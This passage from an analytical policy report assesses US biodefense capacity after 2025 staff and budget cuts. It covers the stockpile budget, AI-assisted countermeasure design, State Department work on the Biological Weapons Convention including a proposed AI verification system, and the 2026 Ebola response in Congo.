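The estimate is also too low for other reasons. ASPR reduced its earlier figures for an anthrax vaccine, a smallpox vaccine and two Ebola treatments because those figures did not fit past appropriations or manufacturers' capacity. The stockpile's figure covers replacing its current products and adding new ones, but not meeting all of ASPR's targets.

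The small gap shown for NIH is the least reliable number in the table. NIH calculated its figures using a budget category that predates NIAID's decision to drop biodefense as a program area, and ASPR warns that the figures overstate the relevant work. ASPR also lists the antiviral drug discovery centers among the projects NIH will support, although NIH terminated those centers' awards in March 2025.

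Despite these faults, the estimate is a useful comparison for the administration's request. For 2027 the administration asked for about $1.8 billion for BARDA, BioShield and pandemic flu together, including the salaries it wanted to move elsewhere. That is 13 percent of what ASPR's specialists thought necessary. For the stockpile, it asked for about half of what they thought necessary.

When a BioShield product succeeds, the stockpile takes on the cost of restocking it. The stockpile took over two products in fiscal year 2025, treatments for anthrax and botulism, and expects up to 11 more by 2029. ASPR estimates that restocking these products would cost $142 million in 2026 and $784 million in 2027. With a budget of $1 billion, the stockpile would have about $216 million left in 2027 for antibiotics, flu drugs, storage and everything else. It will presumably have to delay some purchases.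 The freeze-dried smallpox vaccine Jynneos, for example, is due to transfer to the stockpile in 2027 and would cost $120 million a year.

Delaying purchases of a countermeasure can cost the government more than it saves. If the government is the only buyer and stops ordering, the company may close the production line. ASPR warns that the country could then lose both the product and the money it spent developing it.

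Some of the administration's allies share this concern. Gerald Parker, Trump's former senior director for biosecurity, praises the HHS reorganization in the Washington Examiner's *Why biodefense must be a national security priority* (2026). He also calls for a "broader, stronger" stockpile and points to smallpox, which he suspects other countries may hold in secret. He wants Congress to renew the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, the 2006 law that established ASPR's leadership post.

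The stockpile still works, and in 2026 it supplied anthrax vaccine for people in Utah who may have been exposed while examining dead cattle. It fits the definition of a weakened program because its budget can't cover its mandate, but the 2025 cuts did not cause the shortfall. ASPR wrote that appropriations for countermeasures "have never been sufficient" to meet all requirements.

### Using AI to design countermeasures

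The government has also added some capacity since 2025. The clearest example is at the Pentagon, where a former health official who led Operation Warp Speed, the program that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines, is involved in using AI to develop defenses against pandemics and biological weapons. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that part of the work is analyzing billions of small changes to antibodies to see how to respond to new forms of the coronavirus.

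Antibodies are proteins that attach to a virus and can block it. When the virus mutates, an old antibody may no longer fit, and scientists look for a version that does. Each position in the protein can hold any of 20 amino acids, so changing only seven positions gives 20⁷ combinations, or 1.28 billion. No laboratory could make and test them all, but software can predict which versions are most likely to attach, and scientists can then test a few hundred.

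This could be valuable against a redesigned virus, since the same method might adapt an existing antibody to it. But the only source for the Pentagon project is one newspaper article, which doesn't give the project's budget, staff or results. The project can reasonably be counted as added capacity, though outsiders can't tell how much.

In the multiyear budget, BARDA also proposes to invest in AI methods that speed up countermeasure development, and in AI-enabled digital tools and wearable devices that could serve as diagnostics. OpenAI has said it wants to give officials access to Rosalind, a version of its GPT model for biological defense. To use it, agencies would need biologists who could check the model's suggestions.

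Better design would shorten only part of the development of a countermeasure. Regulators authorized the first COVID-19 vaccine about 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence became public. Software that produced the spike protein's structure instantly would have saved at most the six weeks that scientists took to publish it. Most of the remaining time went to testing and manufacturing. AI might save more time by choosing candidates less likely to fail in trials, but a company would still have to run the trials and make the doses.

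The new work also doesn't replace the antiviral centers that NIH ended, one of which combined AI design with laboratory testing. The Pentagon's antibody project may do something similar for one type of drug. BARDA's AI plans are less secure because they depend on a general development budget that the administration has asked Congress to cut by about $290 million, not counting the salaries it wants to move to another budget line.

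## The State Department and biological weapons diplomacy

The Biological Weapons Convention is meant to stop governments from making weapons out of pathogens, and the State Department represents the United States at its meetings. On 11 July 2025 the department laid off more than 1,300 people, including weapons specialists. Ten weeks later President Trump told the UN that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the treaty, using an AI system to verify compliance. By late November 2026 the administration did not appear to have published a plan for that system.

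### What the work requires

The convention has no inspectors, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, calls it "a gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings."

Governments therefore have to judge for themselves whether others are complying. A plant with large fermentation tanks could make vaccines or anthrax, so analysts have to compare what a country has declared with its purchases, its scientific papers and intelligence. The State Department's pre-reorganization page *Office of Chemical and Biological Weapons Affairs* lists this kind of assessment among the office's duties.

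A delegation also needs enough people to cover several meetings at once. The convention's members decide by consensus, so one country can hold up a sentence, and they settle much of the wording in small groups that meet at the same time. On one day in August 2026, five groups met and some countries had only one delegate, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by an independent observer. Under Biden, the US special representative to the convention was Kenneth Ward, who had 30 years' experience in arms control and led a team of experts, according to HSToday. The Trump administration does not appear to have named a successor.

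Diplomats need scientists to advise them, for example on whether a proposed rule would still make sense once AI can design viruses. They also need money to offer, because many developing countries joined the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) partly for its promise of help with peaceful biology and are more likely to accept new checks if that help arrives. The State Department's Biological Policy Staff offered other governments remote help with the reports that members file on their laboratories and other relevant activities, according to *Department of State, Office of Biological Policy Staff* in the BWC Article X database.

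### The merger

Before 2025, two State Department bureaus shared responsibility for biological weapons diplomacy. The nonproliferation bureau, which tried to stop weapons from spreading, housed the Biological Policy Staff and an office that funded threat reduction abroad, according to the State Department's *Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation*. The arms control bureau housed the compliance analysts. This division had caused confusion for years, and the department's Office of Inspector General had recommended that the two bureaus write a joint paper setting out what each did on the Biological Weapons Convention.

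Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a reorganization on 22 April 2025 that included a 15 percent cut to US-based staff. One purpose was to remove offices whose missions the administration considered at odds with national security, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The detailed plan, which the department sent to Congress on 29 May, affected about 300 bureaus and offices (*State Department Unveils Reorganization Plan*, The Foreign Service Journal, 2025).

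The plan merged the two weapons bureaus into one Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation, with 13 offices. The State Department's *Congressional Notification Transmittal Letter* (2025) describes the purpose as rationalizing work on "nuclear policy and nonproliferation" and does not mention biology in that description. Three of the offices would cover arms control, verification, compliance and the defense of allies, and two would lead nonproliferation policy.

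The merger is probably the least harmful part of the reorganization. Current and former officials quoted in *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices* (Kimball, 2025) expected it to reduce the government's capacity because one assistant secretary would have to do the work of two. But administrations of both parties had reshuffled these bureaus four times since the late 1990s, according to the same article. According to a June analysis by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the old division was hard to explain even to other officials because both bureaus worked on biological weapons. The analysis concluded that funding and staff would matter much more than the number of bureaus.

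### The layoffs

A court had blocked the layoffs until the Supreme Court let them go ahead in July. On 11 July the department sent notices to 1,107 civil servants and 246 Foreign Service officers, and it expected nearly 3,000 people to leave in all, according to Bloomberg's *State Department Starts Laying Off 1,300 Staff in Major Purge* (2025). More than four in five of those laid off were civil servants, whom the department relies on for specialized knowledge of treaties because Foreign Service officers change posts every few years.

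The department told employees that it planned no further layoffs and would finish the changes by 4 August, according to Government Executive (2025). At the time, the Senate had not confirmed Thomas DiNanno, the nominee to oversee all the weapons bureaus.

There is no public count of how many people worked on biological weapons before or after 11 July, but accounts from former staff give some idea of what happened to particular offices. One civil servant, a scientist who advised on chemical and biological weapons and managed more than $50 million in nonproliferation programs, wrote anonymously in The Foreign Service Journal (2025) that the layoffs removed "virtually all working-level federal positions" in the adviser's office. The office stayed on the organization chart because Congress had created it by statute. Similar offices in the same bureau lost nobody.

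Another anonymous writer, who had retired from nuclear nonproliferation work in March 2025, told The Foreign Service Journal (2025) that the layoffs had "wiped out" the offices for multilateral disarmament diplomacy and that nobody was left who knew how to handle the issues that come up all year in Geneva. A different former official wrote in an opinion essay for The Steady State (2025), a group of former national security officials, that the whole disarmament office had been eliminated without explanation.

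| Office or function | What the department did in 2025 | What is known about its staff |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Policy Staff | Merged its bureau into the new one | No public figures; unclear whether it remains a separate office |
| Compliance analysis for the convention | Merged its bureau into the new one | No public figures |
| Statutory office running weapons nonproliferation programs | Kept | Nearly all working-level federal posts cut, according to a laid-off adviser |
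| Multilateral disarmament diplomacy | Closed, according to former officials | Whole office reportedly lost |
| Envoy for critical and emerging technology | Closed, with its duties assigned to the cyber bureau | Most specialists reportedly cut |
| Bureau of Emerging Threats | Created | No public figures |

These accounts are serious, but they are weaker evidence about biological weapons than about nuclear and chemical ones. The disarmament office dealt with bodies such as the UN's Conference on Disarmament, and neither former official says it handled the Biological Weapons Convention. In September 2025 members of Congress wrote to Rubio that both old bureaus had lost expert leaders and that it was unclear who now led on several kinds of weapons. In the letter, published by Rep. John Garamendi's office, they asked who would represent the country at a long list of nuclear, chemical and conventional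 arms meetings, but the list did not include the convention. They asked for answers by 20 October, and no reply appears to be public.

The State Department closed the office of its technology envoy and its office for scientific cooperation, and planned to give their work to its cyber bureau. The specialists due to move included AI experts and scientists with doctorates, but a former official said the layoffs had largely eliminated both offices, according to Nextgov's *State Department cuts hit cyber diplomats doing international engagements* (2025). A source told FedScoop that most of the envoy's subject experts had lost their jobs.

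The department added the Bureau of Emerging Threats, which covers hostile uses of AI as well as cyberspace, outer space and the seabed. It might in time supply some of the missing AI knowledge. In March 2026 DiNanno (2026), in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, told senators that the bureau would promote American AI security abroad and punish adversaries' malicious use of AI. He did not describe any biological work by the bureau.

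### The President's pledge

In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025, Trump blamed "reckless experiments overseas" for the pandemic and said that many countries were continuing dangerous research. He said his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust."

The offer was striking because the United States had opposed formal verification for more than two decades. It also matched the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's request for American leadership on verification. But the offer took up less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, and neither the White House nor the State Department published a paper explaining it, according to *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a post on the disarmament blog The Trench, whose author has attended the treaty's meetings for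 29 years.

The treaty's members met in Geneva that December, and the United States submitted no working paper on the idea. Instead it held a lunchtime event on 15 December with officials from the war, health and energy departments. DiNanno, whom the Senate had by then confirmed, led the event. He suggested that AI could help governments fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research, watch supply chains, detect an attack early and trace its source, and improve the screening of DNA orders. He said that AI could also "possibly support eventual verification measures," but the uses he listed did not show how. His last paragraph called for "new thinking" on verification but did not link it to AI. The speakers avoided questions about how anyone would test an AI verification system or keep people's trust in it.

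The Trench was sceptical from the start, but gives some evidence that Washington took the event seriously. Officials as senior as DiNanno rarely attend these meetings, and the author could recall only three earlier cases, in 2001, 2009 and 2011.

The uses DiNanno listed are sensible, but most of them would help governments carry out the treaty at home. Verification means finding out whether another government is breaking it, and software could do only part of that job. Suppose an AI system reviewed 10,000 laboratories, five of which were doing forbidden work. Even if it caught 99 percent of the offenders and wrongly flagged only 1 percent of the others, it would produce about 105 alerts, of which 100 would be false. Someone would have to investigate them all, and the treaty gives nobody the right to visit a laboratory that a government wants to keep closed. A country under suspicion would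 also have little reason to trust a system trained by an American company or agency.

An AI system would therefore increase the need for analysts and for agreed rules on visits. The United States lost some of the people who could help with the analysis. The State Department laid off staff. Former officials cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer said reorganizations also broke up the parts of the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that worked on biological threats. The reports do not give the number of these analysts who moved to similar jobs elsewhere.

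In his March 2026 testimony, DiNanno said that the new bureau, headed by Assistant Secretary Yeaw, was trying to make the system a reality "in the very near term." He credited the bureau with nuclear cooperation agreements, visa denials and intercepted shipments in its first six months, but listed no successes on the biological convention. He gave a combined budget of $9.1 billion for the five bureaus he oversees, which includes the department's counternarcotics and counterterrorism programs. He gave no budget or staff numbers for the verification project, so outsiders can't tell whether it has any money or staff.

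### Four sessions in Geneva

A formal proposal would go to the convention's Working Group, which member countries created in 2022 to strengthen the treaty. The group covers seven subjects, including verification, scientific developments and international assistance, and must report to a review conference in 2027.

| Session | Dates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sixth | 11–22 August 2025 | Members worked through a combined draft of the final report |
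| Seventh | 8–12 December 2025 | Members failed to finish the report and scheduled three more weeks of talks |
| Eighth | 9–13 February 2026 | Modest progress and a brief procedural report |
| Ninth | 17–21 August 2026 | Most of the text provisionally agreed, but no final report |
| Tenth | 7–11 December 2026 (scheduled) | Last session before the group's mandate ends |

Much of the draft concerns new institutions. One body would advise members on science and technology, which could include AI, and another would coordinate assistance to poorer countries. A working group would develop ways to check compliance, possibly including legally binding ones. That group would be the obvious place to work out the details of Trump's idea if it is to become part of the treaty.

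The Sixth Session took up assistance first and reached verification in its second week, according to the United Nations (2025). The chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, hoped the final report would be adopted in December, but the Seventh Session did not adopt it. The annual meeting of all the treaty's members that followed was scheduled for three days, but Russia blocked its agenda and it met for only one. The members did set the dates for 2026. At the end of the Eighth Session, Meyer circulated another version of the draft, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026).

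Of the four sessions, the Ninth has the best record of what the US delegation did. CBW Events reports that the delegation questioned the phrase "legally-binding" in the passage on verification. It also wanted to delete a reference to the Tianjin biosecurity guidelines, a code of conduct for scientists named after a Chinese city, while China wanted the report at least to acknowledge them. The US delegation was the only one that did not accept new wording on choosing scientific advisers from all parts of the world.

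Under the draft, voluntary contributions would pay for assistance to poorer countries. The US objection with the most practical effect was to letting donors outside the treaty's membership, such as the European Union, contribute. Every other delegation that spoke in the plenary wanted to allow this. The United States did not make its reasons clear, and CBW Events read the objection as an apparent change of national policy. The Netherlands warned that it would probably not contribute itself if the EU could not, so excluding outside donors could leave the fund with little to spend.

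The delegation also made compromises. On the last day, the United States and Iran both asked for more time to study a proposal on the members' annual reports, and negotiators agreed on the whole section that afternoon. They settled most of the disputed list of topics for future talks on verification by using language from the treaty.

By the end of the session, members had agreed on 93.5 percent of the text, either formally or in informal talks. The remaining passages include the hardest subjects, such as sanctions and whether the new bodies must also decide by consensus. Even the agreed passages are provisional and will not bind any country if the whole report fails. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding."

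Some delegates have begun to talk privately about working through the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. The protocol could support investigations of suspected attacks, but unlike the convention, it doesn't promise assistance, so developing countries might see less reason to take part.

### How much the old disputes explain

Most of the deadlock predates the cuts. Exporting countries want to decide for themselves whether a buyer might misuse a fermenter or a bacterial strain, while importing countries, some of them under sanctions, want a way to challenge refusals. The two sides have argued about this at every review conference for decades.

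Negotiators spent six years on a protocol that would have added legally binding verification to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected it in July 2001. One of its main reasons was that the protocol would weaken export controls. GAO later concluded that it would not have, according to the Arms Control Association's *BWC Won't Harm Export Controls, GAO Says*. During Trump's first term, a senior official told a treaty meeting that the United States had "carefully reexamined" the earlier effort, according to remarks published by the State Department (2021), but it did not reopen the talks. Verification therefore stayed off the members' agenda for 21 years.

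Washington had already left one verification system after years of work, so other governments had good reason to wait for a written proposal before acting on an unexplained American promise. When the Ninth Session opened in August 2026, the only working paper any government had submitted was Iran's, on attacks against medical and biological facilities.

Russia and Iran, which had raised most of the objections in recent sessions, agreed a week before the Ninth Session to cooperate more closely on the convention. A larger American team could not have made Russia accept the December agenda, and a full staff had not produced a verification system between 2001 and 2024. The Carnegie analysis of June 2025 mainly blamed Russia and China for stalled arms control.

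The staff losses probably matter more in the small groups, where experienced negotiators find wording that two opposing countries can both accept. But the records of the Ninth Session show that the American delegation took part in most of the agenda, which contradicts the retired official's claim that nobody was left to do this work, at least for biological weapons. The delegation's disputes over donors and binding rules seem to have come from instructions from Washington, which more diplomats would not have changed. A fairer test of American capacity would be for the administration to submit a detailed verification plan and have to defend it in several meetings at once.

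### Assistance abroad

The administration has also reduced what its diplomats can offer. In January 2026 it announced that it would leave 66 international organizations, including the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine, which was founded in 1993 and trains scientists and supports civilian research to keep weapons knowledge from spreading. Russia has long accused the center, without evidence, of helping to develop biological weapons. Gregory Koblentz of George Mason University wrote that Russian state media were delighted by the withdrawal (republished with Shaw, 2026, in *Pandora Report 1.23.2026*). The decision may make it harder for American diplomats to rebut such accusations in Geneva, where Russia is pressing for countries to report on military laboratories overseas.

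The United States formally left the World Health Organization (WHO) on 22 January 2026, still owing $278 million in contributions, according to Shaw. A State Department spokesperson cited the WHO's handling of COVID-19. The withdrawal matters to the Biological Weapons Convention because the convention has no doctors or laboratories of its own. If a member asked for help after a suspected attack, WHO staff would be among the first people other governments consulted. American diplomats can still talk to WHO observers at the convention's meetings, which the WHO attends according to the BWC Meeting of States Parties (2025), but the United States no longer has a vote on the WHO's priorities or budget.

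Congress limited the wider cuts to foreign aid. Its compromise bill for 2026 provided about $50 billion, nearly $20 billion more than the administration had requested but 16 percent less than the year before. That total covers everything from HIV treatment to disaster relief, so it is a poor measure of spending on laboratory security. The laid-off adviser's $50 million portfolio illustrates the problem better, because such programs can keep their funding but have few federal employees left to manage them.

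### Weakened, with some parts closed

The United States still supports the Biological Weapons Convention. In March 2025, Rubio called its ban on biological weapons a "fundamental cornerstone of global peace and security" (*Commemorating The 50th Anniversary Of The Biological Weapons Convention*, 2025), and Trump's pledge gave the State Department more to do. The department's work on the treaty is best classified as weakened by lost resources, because the department kept its mandate but lost specialists. Confidence in this classification should be moderate, because it rests on accounts from former staff and the department has published no staffing figures for its biological offices.

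Other parts count as ended by policy. The department closed the technology envoy's office under a written plan, and the administration chose to leave both the WHO and the center in Ukraine. The statutory weapons office is a borderline case. It still has its legal mandate, but the department removed nearly all its working-level staff in one decision and would have to hire again before the office could respond quickly to a crisis.

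There was no AI verification program to cut, so the AI verification system fits neither category. A public budget, a named technical team or a working paper at the Tenth Session would be the first solid evidence that such a program exists.

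## How the reduced system performed in 2025 and 2026

The largest test of the reduced system so far has been an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It had killed 6,082 people there by 29 November 2026, according to World Health Organization figures in Infokava's *Ebola in Congo kills more than 6,000* (2026). The US government responded about as quickly as it had to the two largest earlier Ebola outbreaks and offered more money at the start. But the virus had been spreading for weeks before anyone identified it, and cuts to American aid may be one reason for the delay.

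The clearest damage was in Washington. For about a year the White House had hardly anyone working on biosecurity, and two major policies came out late.

### The response to Ebola in 2026

The cause of the outbreak is Bundibugyo virus, a rare species of Ebola with no approved vaccine or treatment. CDC estimated that the first person caught it around 1 April, according to Think Global Health's *Charting Ebola Responses* (2026). The first known suspected patient, a nurse in the city of Bunia, had symptoms on 24 April. The WHO heard of a possible outbreak on 5 May, and laboratory tests confirmed it on 15 May. By then there were 246 suspected cases and 65 suspected deaths, making the outbreak about five times as large as the West African one was when officials announced it in 2014.

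The number of confirmed and suspected cases doubled in the next ten days. If the virus was spreading that fast, an alarm ten days earlier would have come at about 120 cases instead of 246, and one 20 days earlier at about 60. Some of the increase probably came from health workers searching harder, so the virus may have spread more slowly.

American officials moved quickly once laboratories had confirmed the outbreak. CDC activated its emergency operations center two days later. By 5 June it had published a risk assessment, planning scenarios and an overview of its response, according to CDC's *Risk to the U.S. Population from the 2026 Ebola Disease Outbreak* (2026). All three appeared in the weekly publication whose staff had received layoff notices in October 2025.

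The most careful comparison with earlier outbreaks is Michaud and Kates's KFF analysis, *Comparing U.S. Ebola Outbreak Response Capabilities and Practices Over Time* (2026).

| | West Africa, 2014–2016 | Congo, 2018–2020 | Congo, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine at the start | No | Yes | No |
| Armed conflict in the area | No | Yes | Yes |
| CDC emergency center activated | 110 days after confirmation | 10 months after | 2 days after |
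| Early US money | $21 million by August 2014 | $98 million in 11 months | $375 million pledged in five weeks |
| CDC staff sent or present | 5 sent at first | 5 sent at first, 17 by May 2019 | 23 in Congo, over 100 in Uganda |
| Lead US agency | USAID | USAID | State Department |
| Cases and deaths | 28,610 and 11,323 | 3,470 and 2,287 | 12,366 and 6,082 in Congo by 29 November |

The size of the outbreak does not fully explain the larger sum in 2026. When the West African epidemic reached the size that this one had by early June, which took about six months, the US Agency for International Development (USAID) had spent only about $21 million on it. The State Department had committed $270 million to the 2026 outbreak by 12 June.

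Published counts of CDC staff in Congo conflict. Truthout's *As Ebola Virus Spreads, We See the Terrifying Effects* reports that Friends of USAID, an advocacy group made up mainly of former employees, estimated that CDC had one person on the ground, compared with more than 30 in 2018. *US funding cuts have hampered response to the deadly Ebola crisis* (Kent and Hansler, 2026, CNN) reports that CDC put its staff in Congo at nearly 30 in May. The advocates may have counted only people in the outbreak zone. Both sides have an interest in the number, but CDC's figure is at least similar to its staffing in 2019.

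The biggest change was in who ran the response. The administration dissolved USAID in 2025 and gave its role to two State Department bureaus, which have also lost staff. The United States has also left the WHO, and this is the first large Ebola outbreak in which the two have not formally coordinated. American officials still work with other UN agencies, and the US CDC helps lead the laboratory and surveillance work under the plan that Congo, the WHO and Africa CDC drew up. John Lowe, who co-leads the American network of hospitals equipped for Ebola, told the Washington news site NOTUS in May that conversations were happening but seemed to lack structure and organization.

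### Why officials found the outbreak late

Aid groups and Democrats in Congress blame the cuts. The International Rescue Committee, which works in the area, said severe funding cuts had weakened disease surveillance in eastern Congo. Semafor's *Ebola outbreak prompts scrutiny of Trump cuts* (2026) reported, citing the advocacy group ONE Campaign, that total American aid to Congo fell from $1.4 billion in 2024 to $451 million in 2025.

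The most specific evidence is testimony from Nicholas Enrich, a former USAID official, about an Ebola outbreak in Uganda in early 2025, when the agency was seeking exemptions from the aid cuts. He said officials told staff to "deprioritize" work on Ebola and "any monitoring and surveillance activities," according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *The Ebola Outbreak Is a Test of International Health Cooperation*. Groups that had used American money for rapid response and safe burials then laid off community health workers, the people who might notice several unexplained deaths in a village.

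A senior State Department official denied any effect, telling reporters that no USAID person or program in the region would have detected the outbreak and that Ebola funding had carried over when the agency closed. This is also a claim about what would have happened, and it comes from the department in charge of the response. Health funding did hold up better than total aid. The United States spent $165.8 million on health programs in Congo in fiscal year 2025, slightly more than in 2018, according to Michaud and Kates.

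Factors unrelated to the US cuts could well explain the slow detection of the outbreak. The most widely available tests in Congo do not reliably detect Bundibugyo virus, so even a well-funded clinic could have received a negative result and treated the patient for something else. Once doctors suspected an outbreak, they had to send samples from Ituri province to a laboratory in Kinshasa. Fighting had also driven people from their homes, and miners and traders often crossed the borders.

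Del Olmo Suárez-Llanos, García-Vaz and Diago-Navarro (2026) consider the closest precedent to be a small Bundibugyo outbreak in the Congolese town of Isiro in 2012. Responders contained it quickly without a vaccine, so the lack of one can't fully explain the scale of the 2026 outbreak. But the virus may have spread faster in 2026 because it was close to areas where people travel a great deal.

The other case is Rwanda's 2024 outbreak of Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola. Craig Spencer, a Brown University doctor who has survived Ebola, said he was talking to White House health staff within an hour of hearing about it from a friend in Rwanda. Experimental vaccines and treatments arrived within eight days, according to Salon's *Ebola shows how Trump’s health policies are going global* (2026). His account shows why it helps to have someone at the White House to call. However, Rwanda was not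 at war and Marburg products were ready to ship, whereas trials of candidates against Bundibugyo began only in July 2026.

This evidence makes it plausible that aid cuts delayed detection, but nobody can say by how many days. Any delay would be due mostly to the closure of USAID and the instructions to its staff, and would have little to do with layoffs at CDC.

### Why the outbreak kept growing

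Six months into the Ebola outbreak, health workers had brought most of its early centers under control, and the number of laboratories able to test for the virus had grown from two to more than two dozen. But 400 to 500 people a week were still falling ill, according to a joint statement by the UN and its partners in allAfrica's *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (2026). Two thirds of the deaths occurred outside treatment centers. More than 80 percent of new patients had not been listed as contacts of known patients, Jean Kaseya, the head of Africa CDC, said in November. Kaseya called coordination between Congo and its donors "a collective failure," according to The Rio Times' *Congo Ebola Outbreak Passes 11,500 Cases* (2026).

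The UN statement attributes the continued spread mainly to conflict and displacement, and says late pay for frontline workers slowed the response. The United States shares responsibility for coordination with every other donor. According to the Miller Center's *America knows how to defeat Ebola*, it had committed $727 million by August after a "sluggish start," though Think Global Health had judged the early response prompt. In July Michaud and Kates warned that weak coordination among American agencies could matter more if the outbreak lasted. It has lasted, but no published review has yet shown how that weakness affected the response.

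The outbreak has hardly tested defenses inside the United States. CDC had recorded no cases in the country by mid-November, according to Contagion Live's *Ebola Outbreak Climbs to 11,645 Cases as Deaths Near 5700* (2026). The administration had barred travelers who had recently been in Congo, including American citizens, and sent two infected American health workers to Germany for treatment. In May, CDC urgently asked its employees to volunteer for airport screening, according to Reuters' *US CDC seeks staff for Ebola screening as outbreak response expands* (2026). The request fits earlier reports of empty port health stations, but it is weak evidence of a shortage because agencies often borrow staff in an emergency.

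### Smaller outbreaks and measles

The United States did less in the two African Ebola outbreaks of 2025 than in earlier ones. Spencer said it did not respond to the one in Uganda and that Uganda suffered for it, although other organizations helped contain the outbreak. There were fewer than 100 confirmed cases. When Ebola appeared in Congo later that year, CDC sent two people from its country office of 30, according to NOTUS's *CDC Says It’s Coordinating With the WHO, White House*. Paul Friedrichs, who led the White House pandemic office under Biden, said that was at the low end of what he remembered from earlier outbreaks.

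Measles tests the system differently because a good vaccine exists and the disease spreads where too few people are vaccinated. By September 2026 recorded cases had reached levels not seen in decades, and in November the country lost its measles elimination status. CDC's respiratory disease center, which handles measles, had lost nearly 200 employees since March 2025, and the center that handles Ebola had lost nearly 300. Each loss was about 17 percent of the center's staff, according to a *New York Times* report summarized in Common Dreams' *Trump and RFK Jr.'s Gutting of CDC 'Should Terrify Everyone,' Advocates Say* (2026). CDC as a whole had lost more, 30 percent. Only one of the agency's 11 center directors from March 2025 was still there.

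Staff losses alone are unlikely to explain the return of measles. The outbreak in the Southwest began in January 2025, before the first mass dismissals. CDC's leaders have also done less to promote vaccination. The *Times* found that the new director, Erica Schwartz, had made no public statement on the importance of childhood vaccines. Mother Jones' *Union* (2026) reported that the agency's vaccine advisers had not met in 2026 as of September. Officials at a fully staffed agency could have made the same choices. Mother Jones also writes that CDC has done little about measles, but it gives no evidence, and the agency did issue two advisories on the Southwest outbreak.

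The best available comparison would be between states that kept their pandemic-era health grants and states that lost them, because a court preserved the grants only for the states that had sued. A researcher could check whether measles spread further in the second group, but would have to account for any differences in vaccination rates. Nobody appears to have published such a study. The evidence on bird flu is more reassuring, since monitoring of exposed people continued through 2025.

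### Biosecurity staff at the White House

The fullest account of what happened at the White House is an August 2026 *Washington Post* investigation, republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer. At the end of Biden's term, a team of as many as 30 people coordinated the agencies involved in biosecurity and gave top officials scientific advice. The team shrank rapidly after Trump returned, and at times nobody worked only on biosecurity. The investigation relies mainly on former officials who spoke anonymously, most of whom had served both presidents.

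The administration closed the National Security Council's health security unit. It also emptied the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which was meant to lead the response to a major outbreak. The *Post* reported that the White House removed all the office's staff. NOTUS reported that Biden's staff left and that Gerald Parker, whom Trump had appointed to lead the office, resigned, leaving it empty from mid-2025. The people who filled in included the part-time RAND employee, the junior fellow, an Air Force doctor and two CIA employees with little expertise in the field.

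This partly explains the missed deadlines. The policy on high-risk research came out almost 11 months late, and the DNA screening policy came out 15 months late. Each needed someone to settle disagreements among several agencies and turn the result into rules. One former official told the *Post* that technical staff exist to advise political leaders on "nuanced tradeoffs," and that without them the White House would struggle to write policies that last.

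A White House official replied that the administration was strengthening the Biden-era screening policy, which the official called inadequate and technically limited "despite the staff devoted to developing it." The official, who did not address questions about the staffing changes, said the administration had been developing policy for over a year. A large team can still write a weak policy, as the official suggested, and the finished screening policy is stronger than the one it replaced. This doesn't explain why the rewrite took so long, though the government also took 13 years to update earlier screening guidance without comparable cuts.

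Rebuilding began after Ebola broke out. In early July 2026 the administration appointed Sara Brenner, a former Food and Drug Administration official, to lead the pandemic office, and Rachel Idowu returned to the National Security Council as director of bioresponse. OpenAI has briefed the White House and half a dozen agencies on biological risks. Politico reported in August that the White House was starting an initiative involving its cybersecurity office and a senior health official. Both delayed policies came out after the July appointments, which fits the view that staff mattered. But officials must have written most of the first policy before then, because the White House approved it on 20 July.

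### Weaknesses that predate the cuts

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense had been criticizing US biodefense for a decade. It wrote in *Biodefense in Crisis* (2021) that "little was done" after it warned in 2015 that the country was dangerously vulnerable.

The White House was also poorly organized for earlier Ebola outbreaks. In 2014 President Barack Obama did not appoint a coordinator until the third week of October, seven months after laboratories confirmed the first cases. CSIS's *Health Security Downgraded at the White House* calls that response ad hoc and chaotic. Michaud and Kates's detailed comparison shows that nobody on the National Security Council staff led the 2018 response, because the first Trump administration had disbanded the team that May, although they also write that past responses had dedicated council staff. The gap in 2026 lasted about two months after the outbreak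 was confirmed, which was shorter than the gap in 2014.

A working group that CSIS convened in the fall of 2025 tried to separate old problems from new ones. Its report, *American Biodefense* (Friedrichs et al., 2026), found that every administration since 1996 had published a plan against biological threats, but Congress had never fully funded one and no administration had fully carried one out. Some public health data are still sent by fax. The group concluded that the Trump administration's actions in 2025 had "compounded persistent vulnerabilities." It listed cuts to state health departments, the closure of the intelligence unit that tracked biological threats, and withdrawal from the WHO, which it said reduced the samples the country receives from abroad by 60 percent.

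The report has 40 signatories from both parties, but its list of remedies is stronger than its evidence of harm. Several of its largest figures, such as a 40 percent cut for NIH and 35 percent for BARDA, match what the administration had requested. Congress rejected those two cuts in a law signed the same week the report came out. Biodefense analyst Al Mauroni calls many of the signatories serious experts but questions the report's methods and terms of reference in *U.S. Biopreparedness Needs Direction, But Does This Study Provide It?*.

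Official reviews would be more reliable, and the closest one covers FEMA, which would help run the response to a large biological emergency. According to *FEMA slashed staff without considering the effects on future disaster response* (Newhouse, 2026), GAO found that FEMA had cut staff without considering the effect on future disasters and had no strategic plan for its workforce. In the full title of *FEMA Workforce*, GAO says only that this "may impact" readiness, and it notes that FEMA had staff shortages long before the cuts. GAO does not appear to have published a similar review of the cuts at CDC or ASPR.

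### Which claims of damage hold up

No comparison is possible with a United States that kept its staff, and the government changed several things at once. Even if the Ebola response was worse than it would otherwise have been, the cause might be the end of USAID, the break with the WHO, the empty White House office or the smaller CDC. The first two were policy decisions that would have taken effect even if every health official had stayed.

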